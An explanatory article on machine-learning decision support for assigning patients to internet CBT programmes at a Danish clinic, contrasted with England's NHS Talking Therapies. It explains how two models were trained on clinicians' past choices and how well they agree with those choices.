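# AI decision support for choosing psychological treatments: agreement with clinicians, benefit to patients and the clinician's final decision

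## What treatment choice is the AI meant to support?

AI decision support for psychological treatment is software that suggests which treatment to offer a patient, based on what the patient reports before therapy begins, mostly in questionnaires. A clinician, usually a psychologist, then makes the decision. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from the records of earlier patients. Depression and the anxiety disorders are natural targets because they are common and several treatments work on average. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a first-line treatment for mild to moderate cases, but up to half of patients do not respond sufficiently, according to *Clinical, genetic, and sociodemographic predictors of symptom severity* (2025), a study of internet-delivered CBT.

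*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes John, a fictional 42-year-old accountant who is out of work. His profile is designed to resemble the applicants whom psychologists see at Internetpsykiatrien, Denmark's public clinic for internet therapy. He has sudden attacks of fear, with chest tightness, dizziness and the thought that he is having a heart attack. They often come while he is driving or in a crowded shop, so he goes out less and leaves the errands to his wife. He is also tired and low, and no longer enjoys woodworking or jogging much. If John applied to the clinic, somebody would have to decide whether to treat the panic or the low mood.

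### The disorders and the therapies

The clinic treats four disorders, which NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Manual* (2018, last updated in March 2024) briefly defines. Depression is a pervasive low mood with a loss of interest and enjoyment in ordinary things. Panic disorder involves repeated, unexpected attacks of intense anxiety with physical symptoms, and a marked fear of the next attack. Many people start to avoid places where an attack might happen. Social phobia, or social anxiety disorder, is an intense fear of social or performance situations, and of doing or saying something that others will judge badly. A specific phobia is an extreme and lasting fear, out of proportion to the danger, of one object or situation, such as heights, flying, an animal or an injection.

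Many people have two or more disorders at once, which clinicians call comorbidity. In *Choosing the right treatment*, Maekawa, Jensen and colleagues (2024) cite rates of combined depression and anxiety as high as 58.3% in primary care. NHS England warns that practitioners are fairly good at detecting depression but often miss anxiety disorders. In a 2014 survey, fewer than a quarter of people with an anxiety disorder had ever had a professional recognise it. Long-standing anxiety can bring on episodes of depression. A clinician who sees only John's low mood may treat his depression but not the panic disorder that brings it back.

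CBT is a family of protocols more than a single treatment. These protocols work on what a patient thinks and does in particular situations, through talk in sessions and exercises between them. A depressed patient might start planning rewarding activities again, which is called behavioural activation. Someone with panic disorder might return step by step to the places he avoids and find out whether the catastrophe he fears happens. Internet-delivered CBT (iCBT) puts such a protocol into an online programme that the patient works through at home, usually with a therapist's guidance. At Internetpsykiatrien, a standard course lasts 10 to 12 weeks and combines daily exercises with weekly written support from a psychologist (Tarp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2023, *Therapist perceptions of the implementation of a new screening procedure*).

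In person-centred counselling, the counsellor tries to understand the client's experience from the client's point of view, so that the client can explore feelings and find a direction. The counsellor does not set a programme of exercises. England's health service offers a version developed for depression.

### Intake at Internetpsykiatrien

John would not need a doctor's referral. He would log in to the clinic's website with his civil registration number and fill in an application form. Treatment would be free. The form covers his background, earlier diagnoses, medication, and alcohol and drug use, with open questions about why he is applying and what he expects.

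Since November 2019, the form has automatically turned away people who report, among other things, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, untreated post-traumatic stress disorder, drinking more than 20 units of alcohol a week or receiving psychological treatment elsewhere. It also turns away people who want only conversations with a psychologist. Mathiasen, Sainte-Marie and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing a revised online screening tool in a routine care online clinic*, counted 200 such exclusions in the first six months. John has one or two drinks a night to calm his nerves, which should keep him under the 20-unit limit.

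The questionnaires come with the application. On each of them a higher total means more severe symptoms.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | Depressive symptoms | 0–27 |
| Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) | Anxiety in general | 0–21 |
| Panic Disorder Severity Scale (PDSS) | Panic attacks, fear of further attacks, and the limits they put on daily life | 0–28 |
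| Social Interaction Anxiety Scale (SIAS) | Anxiety in social situations | 0–80 |
| Fear Questionnaire (FQ) | Phobias, including the patient's main phobia | 0–216 |

The PHQ-9 has nine items, each worth 0 to 3 points, and the English service counts a total of 10 or more as a clinical case. A high total does not establish a diagnosis, because most people referred to that service score high on the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 or both, whatever their main problem turns out to be. The GAD-7 does not cover panic attacks or the fear of having one, so a clinic also needs the PDSS.

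John's view of his trouble affects how much the clinic learns about it. The form asks whether he wants help for anxiety, depression or both, or does not know. Maekawa and colleagues report that an applicant who asks only for help with depression receives just the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, so if John thought of himself as simply depressed, he would never fill in the panic scale.

A psychologist then reads the application, including the totals and what the applicant has written, and decides whether to invite him to an interview. One member of the screening team told Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues that the applicant's own words are "actually where we get the most information". Another described applications whose scores suggest clear-cut depression but whose text shows that the person wants help with something the clinic does not treat.

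The interview is a one-hour video assessment in which a licensed psychologist, or one under supervision, works through the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (M.I.N.I.), a structured set of questions about the symptoms of the main psychiatric disorders. These interviews take more of the clinic's resources than any other single task, according to Mathiasen and colleagues, which is one reason to want better sorting beforehand. Staff take unclear cases to a clinical conference, as Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*. An eligible patient then starts one of four programmes, for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia.

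All four programmes are iCBT and use much the same method, so the treatment choice the clinic records is a choice of which disorder to work on.

That choice can be close. Maekawa and colleagues discuss a real patient whose PHQ-9 score was 20 or more, in the severe range, and whose PDSS score was between 11 and 19. The clinic treated the panic disorder, but a clinician could have defended treating either condition. Severe depression may keep a patient from doing the work that anxiety treatment requires, which is a reason to treat the depression first. If the history shows that the anxiety caused the depression, treating the anxiety may relieve both. The patient might also decide the matter by saying which symptoms interfere most with daily life. Maekawa and colleagues think it plausible that either treatment could have helped, so the clinic's record of "panic disorder" reflects one reasonable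 decision rather than the only right one.

### The choice in England

NHS Talking Therapies, formerly called IAPT, is a far larger service. It received 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026, and patients completed 674,683 courses of treatment, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). The recovery rate among completed courses was 50.1%.

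Clinicians there choose the intensity of treatment as well as its type. Under stepped care, a patient generally starts with the least intrusive treatment likely to work and moves to a more intensive one if it does not. Low-intensity treatment is mostly guided self-help, groups or digital programmes, supported by a practitioner trained for that work. High-intensity treatment is a course with a fully trained therapist. NHS England recommends starting with high-intensity therapy for social anxiety disorder, because the evidence for low-intensity treatment is weak, and generally for more severe depression.

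The type of therapy depends on the patient's main problem. For depression, the service can offer CBT, person-centred counselling, interpersonal psychotherapy or brief psychodynamic therapy, among others. For panic disorder and social anxiety disorder, CBT is the only recommended high-intensity treatment. So John could choose counselling if his clinician in England recorded depression as his main problem. With panic disorder, he would probably start with guided self-help based on CBT and have full CBT afterwards.

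The clinician and patient are supposed to decide together which problem is the main one. They consider how severe the two conditions are relative to each other, how much disability each causes, the patient's goals and the clinician's account of what keeps the symptoms going. An online form may collect information beforehand, but NHS England does not want a problem label assigned until a clinician has completed a full assessment. The patient's preference also matters when choosing a therapy, because when treatments work about equally well on average, patients who get the one they prefer tend to do better.

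"Treatment recommendation" thus covers rather different decisions. A Danish psychologist deciding where to start with John chooses among four disorder-specific programmes, while the choice for a depressed patient in England may be between CBT and counselling. A model built for one of these decisions does not help with the other.

### What a model can predict

Models that support the same decision can be built to predict different things. The easiest to learn from clinic records is which treatment a clinician would choose. A clinician-choice model finds patterns linking earlier patients' answers to the treatments clinicians gave them, and applies those patterns to a new patient. Two Danish models built on Internetpsykiatrien's intake decisions are of this type. If such a model gives John a 70% probability for the panic programme, this roughly means that clinicians sent about 70% of patients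 with answers like his to that programme, not that he has a 70% chance of getting better there.

Forecasting how a patient will fare requires records that include symptoms after treatment. *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026) reports such models for depression and anxiety disorders, with moderate performance. They could help staff spot patients who may need extra attention, but they are less useful for choosing between treatments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that John has a 45% chance of recovery in the panic programme. That favours the panic programme only if his chance in the depression programme is lower.

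A benefit model makes that comparison directly, using outcomes to predict which of several treatments would help a given patient most. For example, *Applying precision methods to treatment selection for moderate severe depression* describes a model for choosing between CBT and person-centred experiential therapy. John can take only one programme first, so nobody observes how he would have done in the other. The model has to infer that result from other patients.

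Prognosis is easily confused with benefit from a particular treatment, because a prognosis can sometimes guide the choice of treatment. Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues (2023), in *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy*, describe a study in which patients with a poor prognosis did better with high-intensity CBT than with a low-intensity treatment, while patients with a good prognosis did about equally well with either. The prognosis could guide treatment choice only because the researchers had compared the two treatments at each level of prognosis. *Machine Learning Model for Response to Internet-Delivered CBT vs Antidepressant Medication* (2025) presents a model that predicts early response to internet-delivered CBT (iCBT), which the researchers then tested on people taking antidepressants. If the model had predicted improvement equally well in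 both groups, it would have identified people who tend to improve, without giving a reason to choose iCBT for them.

### Clinical and statistical judgement

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a formula can do such work as well as a trained person. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed twenty studies on topics as varied as academic performance and parole violations. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic methods, recounts that statistical predictions consistently did better than skilled people. Many clinicians were hostile to the finding.

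Later evidence has mostly supported Meehl. *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* reports that the best-known meta-analysis, by Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies in psychology and medicine. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* puts the average advantage of statistical methods at d = 0.12, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, and describes it as small but consistent. Several scholars have concluded from this that people should decide what information matters and a model should combine it.

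These results do not support every model that recommends a therapy. Meehl's comparisons had an external standard, such as whether a student passed or a parolee reoffended, so both the expert and the formula could be wrong. A clinician-choice model has no such standard, because the clinician's decision is itself the right answer. It is closer to what researchers on judgement call a bootstrapping model, a formula fitted to an expert's own ratings. Such formulas can be more accurate than the expert because they apply the expert's policy without lapses of attention, but they are not always. In the studies that *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* brings together, a model of four clinical psychologists' ratings matched patients' test results somewhat better than the psychologists did. A model of forty general practitioners' decisions about antidepressants did slightly worse than the practitioners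 when a guideline expert's judgement was the standard. Fitting a formula to clinicians' decisions can reduce inconsistency, but the model will reproduce any mistake that they all make in the same way.

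## How is a model trained on clinicians' past decisions?

Both Danish clinician-choice models were trained on the records of people who applied to Internetpsykiatrien between 14 November 2019 and 31 December 2022 and whom the clinic then assigned to one of its four programmes. Each record pairs the patient's answers on the application form with the programme the psychologists chose. That choice is the label, meaning the answer the model has to reproduce. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model so that its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test the model on patients whose records they kept out of training.

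Maekawa and colleagues used 1,094 records to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another. Kelly and colleagues used 1,068 records to build PrISM, a small neural network. (Their abstract gives 1,088, but the training set of 801 patients and the test set of 267 add up to 1,068.) Three researchers worked on both models, and the records overlap almost entirely, so neither model is an independent check on the other.

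### The patients in the records

The clinic's revised application form went online six days before the records begin, so all these patients applied through the same form. Most applicants never become part of such data. Mathiasen and colleagues report that in the form's first six months, psychologists approved 471 applicants for a video interview and carried out 378 interviews, only 162 of which led to treatment. Later figures are similar. In 2024 the clinic received 3,796 applications, invited 2,721 people to an interview and offered treatment to 1,304, according to Region Hovedstaden's *Internetpsykiatrien*, a briefing from the health authority for the Copenhagen region. For 2025, eMHIC's *Internetpsykiatrien*, an entry in an international directory of digital mental health services, lists 4,905 video interviews and 1,845 offers of treatment.

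Refused applicants received no treatment that could serve as a label, and the clinic stored no data on those the form rejected automatically. Both models therefore choose among four programmes and cannot answer "none of these". Tarp and colleagues list a raised risk of suicide among the clinic's reasons for exclusion. If an applicant reports frequent thoughts of self-harm on the last item of the PHQ-9, that answer can only raise the PHQ-9 score in PrISM, which counts towards the depression programme. A psychologist who read the same answer would telephone the applicant and, if necessary, direct them to more suitable help.

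Maekawa and colleagues' model cannot take over the work of refusing ineligible applicants, because it would need records of past refusals to learn whom to refuse. The researchers present their results as a promising step towards automating part of the screening, but they also point out that most interviews end with the clinic finding the applicant ineligible.

Maekawa and colleagues also removed everyone who had not completed all five questionnaires, including applicants who had asked only for help with depression and so received only two. They reasoned that these applicants are unlikely to end up in an anxiety programme, so a recommendation would be of little use to them. Removing them changes the mix of patients considerably. In the new form's first six months, 87 of the 162 patients referred to treatment (54%) went into the depression programme. Among the patients whose data they held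 back to test the model, the share was 31%.

PrISM's records were probably filtered in a similar way. About a third of its training patients, 269 of 801, received depression treatment. Kelly and colleagues also don't list having applied for depression treatment alone among the inputs that point most strongly to the depression programme, and it would probably be there if the data contained many such applicants. So when either model suggests depression treatment, the suggestion rests mainly on earlier patients who had asked for help with anxiety or with both conditions, or who were unsure what they needed.

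### Information that only the psychologists had

Both models receive the same questionnaires and background information that the psychologists had, but not the applicant's free text, the interview or the discussion at the clinical conference, all of which could affect the label.

As a result, two patients with identical answers can have different labels. Suppose both have moderate depression and moderate panic symptoms, but only one tells the interviewer that the panic attacks began years before the low mood. The psychologist might choose the panic programme for that patient and the depression programme for the other. A model cannot distinguish the two patients from their questionnaire totals, and training it on a hundred thousand more records of the same kind would not help. It can learn only how often clinicians chose each programme for patients with such answers, so both models give a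 probability for every programme. Kelly and colleagues propose adding the free text to a later version, which might recover some of the missing information.

They call the psychologists' choice the "ground truth", the usual machine-learning term for the answers a model is scored against, but acknowledge that this choice depends on subjective judgement and can vary between clinicians.

### The Bayesian network

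A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow runs from a "parent" to a "child" and means that the child's probabilities depend on the parent's value. The arrows must never form a loop. Multiplying the right entries from the tables gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | Pa(X₁)) × … × P(Xₙ | Pa(Xₙ))

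Here Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the parents of Xᵢ. A variable without parents simply contributes its own overall probability.

In an invented network with three variables, a depression score and a panic score each have an arrow to the treatment. Half of all patients have a high depression score and 40% have a high panic score. Clinicians send 60% of patients with both to the panic programme. The probability that a patient has two high scores and enters the panic programme is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12%. For a new patient known to have two high scores, the probability of entering the programme is that 12% divided by the 20% of patients who have both, which is again 60%.

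Real networks have more variables, but predicting one of them rarely requires all the others. The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once their values are known, no other variable in the network can change the prediction.

Maekawa and colleagues started with 20 variables, one of them the treatment. Six others described the patient's circumstances, such as age, education and income. Most of the rest were questionnaire totals and subtotals, which they had cut into bands, so that a PHQ-9 total of 12 became "10–14". They first let an algorithm find the arrows by hill climbing. The search starts from a random network and tries adding, removing or reversing an arrow. It keeps the changes that improve a score and stops when no further change helps. The score was the Bayesian information criterion, which in one common form is

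log L − (k/2) log n

where L is the probability that the network gives to the observed data, k is the number of probabilities it has to estimate and n is the number of patients. A new arrow usually improves the first term, but it also increases k, so it survives only if it explains enough to justify the extra estimates. A search of this kind can get stuck on a network that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. To reduce that risk, Maekawa and colleagues restarted it 1,000 times from random positions and disturbed the network five times in each run. About 2% of the values were missing, and the procedure filled them in from the current network, refitted the network and repeated the two steps until the estimates settled.

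All six background variables were left out of the model because the search found no link between them and anything else. The Markov blanket of the treatment contained the bands for the PHQ-9, the SIAS, the Fear Questionnaire total and one general phobia rating. It did not contain the Panic Disorder Severity Scale (PDSS), although panic disorder was one of the most common labels. The penalty may be part of the reason, because the PDSS was split into six bands, and an arrow from it to the treatment would multiply the number of probabilities to estimate by six.

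### What the psychologist changed

Esben Jensen, a psychologist who had worked in the clinic and was one of the paper's authors, then revised the network. He removed the Fear Questionnaire total and the total phobia score because each was the sum of other variables in the network. He also removed the general phobia rating, which measures how severe a phobia is but doesn't indicate which disorder the patient has.

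Jensen relied more on clinical experience when he removed the blood and injury phobia subscale. The clinic's programme for specific phobia treats one phobia, so whether a patient has a dominant fear matters more than whether several fears add up to a high subtotal. The subscale's items are also ambiguous. A person with agoraphobia, the fear of places that are hard to leave, might avoid hospitals because they are crowded and far from home. Someone with social phobia might avoid them because a visit means talking to strangers. Jensen thought two other items were better signs of a specific phobia: whether the patient reported having one, and how strongly they avoided the thing they feared most.

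The team also reduced each questionnaire to three bands or fewer, so that more patients fell into each. Jensen was unsure about some of the arrows. Where they could affect the prediction, the researchers tried the alternatives and kept the version with the best AUC. The finished network has nine variables, and four of them are enough for a prediction:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| PHQ-9 total | 0–9, 10–19, 20 or more |
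| PDSS total | 0–10, 11–19, 20 or more |
| SIAS total | 0–15, 16–40, 41 or more |
| Reported phobia | Yes, no |

(For individual patients, the paper gives the two lower SIAS bands as 0–20 and 21–40.)

The revised network matched the clinic's choices better than the network the algorithm had found alone. It is hard to say why, because the bands and the arrows changed together. Jensen also knew how this clinic makes its decisions, which helps predict them whether or not they are best for patients.

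Three of the four variables have three values and one has two, so there are only 54 possible kinds of patient (3 × 3 × 3 × 2). The 932 training records include about 17 patients of each kind on average. The original bands for the same variables would have given 240 kinds, with an average of fewer than four patients in each.

### Two patients who differ in one score

Maekawa and colleagues describe several patients from the test data. Cases 3 and 6 both had a PHQ-9 total between 10 and 19, a PDSS total of 10 or less and no reported phobia. They differed only in social anxiety, with case 3 in the lowest SIAS band and case 6 in the highest. The table gives the model's probability for each programme, with the 95% credible interval in brackets.

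| Programme | Case 3: low SIAS | Case 6: high SIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 82% (68–96%) | 37% (25–55%) |
| Panic disorder | 13% (4–30%) | 5% (0–12%) |
| Social phobia | 5% (0–9%) | 56% (36–68%) |
| Specific phobia | under 1% | 2% (1–7%) |

The clinic treated both patients for depression, which was the model's first suggestion for case 3 and its second for case 6.

For case 3, the paper prints probabilities of 82.47%, 12.51%, 5.01% and 0.01%, which are almost exactly what 33, 5, 2 and 0 patients out of 40 would give. The small differences fit the Bayesian method, which adds a tiny fraction of a patient to every count so that no probability is exactly zero. The percentages for case 6 similarly fit a group of 43 patients, with 24 treated for social phobia, 16 for depression, 2 for panic disorder and 1 for a specific phobia. Maekawa and colleagues do not print these counts, but if this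 inference is right, the finished model works much like a lookup table, finding the earlier patients with the same four values and reporting what share of them received each treatment.

The researchers calculated the credible intervals by drawing 100 new random samples from the training patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and estimating the probabilities again each time. The interval is the shortest range that holds 95% of the results. It is wide for case 6 because a share based on about 43 people can change considerably when a few of them are replaced. With 4,000 such patients the interval would be narrow, but the model could still give 56% for social phobia and 37% for depression, because clinicians had divided such patients between the two programmes.

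Maekawa and colleagues advise clinicians to look first at the programme with the highest probability and then check whether its range overlaps with those of the other programmes. They write that the first suggestion is very likely correct if there is no overlap. If the ranges do overlap, they advise the clinician to consider how the competing disorders affect each other and perhaps discuss the options with the patient.

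The advice for overlapping ranges seems sensible, but the advice for ranges that don't overlap is too strong. In Case 3, the range for depression doesn't overlap with any other, yet about 18% of similar patients received a different treatment. The gap between the ranges shows that depression was clearly the most common choice for such patients, but it doesn't show that the choice was settled.

### PrISM's inputs

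PrISM uses much more of the application form than the Bayesian network, which puts a questionnaire total into one of three bands. PrISM has 91 inputs, and 67 of them are the individual items of the five questionnaires. Another is an extra PHQ question about how far the symptoms interfere with work, home and relationships, and three more come from a quality-of-life questionnaire. The rest cover education, alcohol, drug use, medication, source of income, any reported phobia, earlier diagnoses of anxiety or depression, and the treatment the patient applied for. PrISM does not use age or sex.

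PrISM's suggestion already reflects what the patient asked for. Kelly and colleagues found that two answers were among the strongest predictors of the depression programme: asking for help with both anxiety and depression, and not knowing which to ask for. Asking for help with both was also the strongest predictor against the specific phobia programme. Using these answers is reasonable in a model of how the clinic decides, since psychologists consider the patient's wishes too. But it makes PrISM less independent than Kelly and colleagues imply when they suggest it could serve as a "confirmatory second opinion". If the patient's request is part of why both the psychologist and PrISM favour depression treatment, the request is counted twice.

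Earlier diagnoses raise a similar problem, because they record what some other clinician once concluded.

### From answers to four probabilities

PrISM turns the answers into probabilities in two steps, which Kelly and colleagues designed to resemble the way clinicians already use questionnaires. The first step gives each questionnaire a learned total, which they call a pseudosum score:

s = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ)

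The x's are the patient's answers and the w's are weights that the model learns, which cannot be negative. An ordinary PHQ-9 total gives every answer a weight of 1. In PrISM, the first two PHQ-9 items, loss of interest and low mood, have the most influence on the depression score. The anxiety score depends almost entirely on two of the seven GAD-7 items, trouble relaxing and being unable to stop worrying. On the panic scale, the most important item is worry about having another attack.

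The second step combines these scores with the background information, which skips the first step. For each programme, PrISM multiplies every score by another weight and adds the results. Here negative weights are possible, so a high social anxiety score can count against the panic programme. The outcome is four numbers, z₁ to z₄, which may have any size. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities:

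p₁ = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)]

and likewise for the other three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that panic disorder gets 2, depression 1, social phobia 0 and specific phobia −1. Softmax turns these into 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Only the differences between the numbers matter, so −5, −6, −7 and −8 would produce the same four percentages. An applicant for whom all four programmes are a poor match can therefore receive the same confident-looking result as one who clearly belongs in the panic programme.

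During training, the algorithm went through the 801 patients 2,000 times, changing the weights a little after each batch of 32. Only 70 of those patients had been treated for a specific phobia. Kelly and colleagues considered adding copies of such records to balance the groups, but decided against it because the model might have learned the peculiarities of a few people. With so many inputs and so few patients, there was a risk of this in any case, so they used L1 regularisation. This adds a penalty to the prediction error:

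quantity to minimise = prediction error + 0.001 × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of each weight, so the weights of many inputs shrink to zero and only inputs that improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty remain. L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the weights, gave similar accuracy but spread the weight over more inputs. Six inputs made up 80% of the total weight for a programme under L1, compared with as many as eleven under L2. Kelly and colleagues chose L1 because a short list of reasons is easier for a clinician to read.

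The short list is somewhat arbitrary. When two inputs carry much the same information, L1 may keep one and discard the other, and the choice can be random. Kelly and colleagues trained the model 30 times to see how much this mattered. The PDSS was always the strongest predictor of the panic programme. For depression, the PHQ-9 came first in 21 runs and an earlier diagnosis of depression in the other nine. Retraining PrISM could therefore change the explanation for the same recommendation, and a weight of zero does not mean that a question is clinically unimportant.

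The weights also reflect the clinic's past choices, not the causes of illness. For example, drug use is the input that counts most strongly against the panic programme. This weight reflects which applicants entered the programme between 2019 and 2022 and does not show whether drugs protect people from panic attacks.

### Monte Carlo dropout

A single run of PrISM would give one probability per programme, without a measure of its uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues therefore run it many times for each patient, randomly switching off some of its connections each time, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout does this only during training, to keep a network from relying too heavily on any one input, whereas Monte Carlo dropout also does it when the network makes predictions. *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, a study of medical images,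 compares the method to consulting a group of slightly different models.

In the version of PrISM that clinicians later tried, each connection had a 5% chance of being off, and the model ran 100 times per patient, as Kelly and colleagues explain in their interview study. If p₁, …, p_N are the probabilities that N runs give to one programme, then

mean: μ = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

variance: σ² = [(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_N − μ)²] / N

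PrISM reports the mean as its probability, and the variance measures its uncertainty. If four runs give the panic programme 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the mean is 55% and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 11 percentage points. Runs of 54%, 55%, 55% and 56% have the same mean but a standard deviation of less than one point. The decision in the second example is still close despite the low variance, because the model estimates that clinicians choose the panic programme for only slightly more than half of such patients.

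The spread also depends on what share of the connections the researchers switch off. Kelly and colleagues note that people usually set this rate by rule of thumb. The medical-imaging study used rates of 10% and 20%. A higher rate in PrISM would generally widen the spread for the same patient. Comparing the spread for two patients within PrISM makes sense, but reading it as a range that has a 95% chance of containing the right probability would require a separate check against real decisions.

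### Patient 1

Clinicians see the results as a violin plot, in which each programme has its own shape along a probability scale. The shape is thick where many runs landed and thin where few did, and a small box inside it marks the median and the middle half of the runs. When one programme is clearly and consistently the most probable, its shape is compact and sits at the high end of the scale, while the other three lie near zero. If the shapes are long and overlap, the order of the programmes depends on which connections were off.

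Kelly and colleagues work through an example from the test data, whom they call patient 1. This patient's answers resemble what one might expect from somebody like John, with both panic and low mood:

| Questionnaire | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 15 | Moderately severe depression |
| PDSS | 13 | Moderate panic disorder |
| GAD-7 | 17 | Severe anxiety |
| SIAS | 22 | Below the threshold for social phobia |

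On the Fear Questionnaire, the patient scored zero for both the main phobia and overall phobic symptoms, which makes a specific phobia unlikely. PrISM ranked panic disorder first, which was also the psychologists' choice. But the shapes for panic disorder and depression were wide and overlapped. Kelly and colleagues read the plot as showing that either treatment was credible, which a program that printed only "panic disorder" would have hidden.

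The clinician can then ask for the reasons behind any of the four probabilities. PrISM multiplies each score by the weight it used in the prediction and ranks the results. For patient 1, the PDSS score did most to raise the probability of the panic programme, while the low social anxiety score lowered it slightly. The PHQ-9 score did most to raise the probability of depression treatment, followed by the patient's request for help with both conditions, while the PDSS score lowered it. The factors against depression treatment were larger than those against the panic programme, which partly explains why the panic programme had the higher probability.

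One level further down, the display shows which answers contributed to a score. The first two PHQ-9 items contributed most to this patient's depression score, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that an interviewer could use this information to decide what to ask about. For patient 1, it might be more useful to ask whether the panic attacks or the low mood came first, because none of PrISM's 91 inputs records that order.

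## How often do the models agree with clinicians?

The Bayesian network's first suggestion matched the psychologists' choice for 109 of the 162 patients in its test (67.3%), and PrISM's matched for 207 of 267 (77.5%). Both tests covered only people whom the clinic had accepted for treatment, and probably few of them had asked for help with depression alone. That makes the task harder, because a model could have matched the clinic on nearly all applicants with that request by suggesting the depression programme every time.

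### The Bayesian network's test

A confusion matrix counts the patients for each combination of clinicians' choice and model's suggestion. In this one, from Maekawa and colleagues, each row shows the patients who received a particular treatment at the clinic, and the matches are in bold.

| Clinic's choice | Model: depression | Model: panic disorder | Model: social phobia | Model: specific phobia | Total |
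|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | **34** | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50 |
| Panic disorder | 6 | **42** | 6 | 2 | 56 |
| Social phobia | 5 | 8 | **28** | 0 | 41 |
| Specific phobia | 2 | 6 | 2 | **5** | 15 |
| Total | 47 | 64 | 44 | 7 | 162 |

Each row gives the recall for a treatment, which is the share of patients given that treatment whom the model identified. Recall was 75% for panic disorder (42 of 56), 68% for both depression and social phobia, and 33% for specific phobia. Each column gives the precision, which is the share of the model's suggestions for a treatment that matched the clinic's choice. The model suggested the specific phobia programme only seven times, and five of those suggestions (71%) matched.

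Balanced accuracy, the average of the four recalls, is 61%. It is lower than the plain agreement because the 15 patients with a specific phobia count as much as the 56 with panic disorder.

Some of this agreement could be reached without a model. The panic programme was the most common treatment in the test, so a rule that sent everyone to it would have matched the clinic for 56 of 162 patients, or 34.6%. The network matched the clinic about twice as often. The rule's balanced accuracy would be 25%, because it would be right for every panic patient and wrong for everyone else.

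Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction. It asks how many matches there would be if the model gave out the same number of suggestions for each programme (47, 64, 44 and 7) but distributed them among the patients at random. The expected share of matches is

pₑ = (50 × 47 + 56 × 64 + 41 × 44 + 15 × 7) / 162² = 7,843 / 26,244 = 0.299

Kappa then compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with this figure:

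κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.673 − 0.299) / (1 − 0.299) = 0.53

The network therefore covers slightly more than half the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

These figures are fairly imprecise because they come from only 162 patients. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 74% for agreement and about 0.43 to 0.64 for kappa. For recall on specific phobia, which is based on 15 people, the interval is 15% to 58%.

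Maekawa and colleagues do not find the mismatches surprising, given how often depression and anxiety occur together. One mismatch, case 7, probably has a different cause. The patient reported a phobia, had middling scores for depression and panic, and had little social anxiety. The network gave panic disorder 67% and specific phobia 33%, but the clinic treated the phobia. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the patient may have asked for that treatment, because people who seek help for a phobia usually know what they want treated. In case 8, the patient had low scores throughout and a reported phobia, so the network gave specific phobia 81%, but the clinic treated panic disorder.

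### Counting the second suggestion

In both of those cases the clinic's choice was the network's second suggestion, as it was in 37 of the 53 mismatches. Adding those 37 to the 109 matches gives 146 of 162 patients, the 90.1% that Maekawa and colleagues report in their conclusions. The clinic's choice was the network's third suggestion for 15 patients and its last for one.

A list of two is much easier to get right than a single answer. Depression and panic disorder together accounted for 106 of the 162 patients, so always naming those two would have scored 65.4%. The network's list does much better, omitting the clinic's choice for 16 patients compared with 56 for the fixed pair. But a patient can start only one programme. For somebody like John, a list of panic disorder and depression would almost certainly contain the clinic's choice, and the psychologist would still have to choose between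 the two.

### PrISM's test

Kelly and colleagues report these results for PrISM:

| Clinic's choice | Model: depression | Model: panic disorder | Model: social phobia | Model: specific phobia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | **72** | 8 | 9 | 0 | 89 |
| Panic disorder | 10 | **69** | 8 | 3 | 90 |
| Social phobia | 13 | 5 | **45** | 1 | 64 |
| Specific phobia | 0 | 2 | 1 | **21** | 24 |
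| Total | 95 | 84 | 63 | 25 | 267 |

(Their text gives 90 patients for depression and 89 for panic disorder, the reverse of the matrix, which makes no practical difference.)

The 95% confidence interval for PrISM's agreement is about 72% to 82%. Always naming panic disorder would have matched the clinic for 33.7% of these patients. Kappa, calculated as before, is 0.68, with an interval of about 0.61 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy is 0.79, slightly higher than the plain agreement, because this time the model identified the rarest treatment best.

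PrISM correctly identified 21 of the 24 patients with a specific phobia (88%, interval 69% to 96%). The whole interval is above the network's. Maekawa and colleagues attribute their network's poor result to the small number of such patients. This can't be the whole explanation, because PrISM was trained on only 70 of them and the network probably on more, about 86 if its training and test sets had the same proportion of these patients.

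The inputs are a more likely reason. PrISM's two strongest signs of a specific phobia are how strongly the patient avoids the thing they fear most and the overall phobia rating, both from the Fear Questionnaire. Neither is among the four variables that decide the network's prediction. The only information those variables give about phobias is whether the patient reports one, and many people in the other programmes would also report one.

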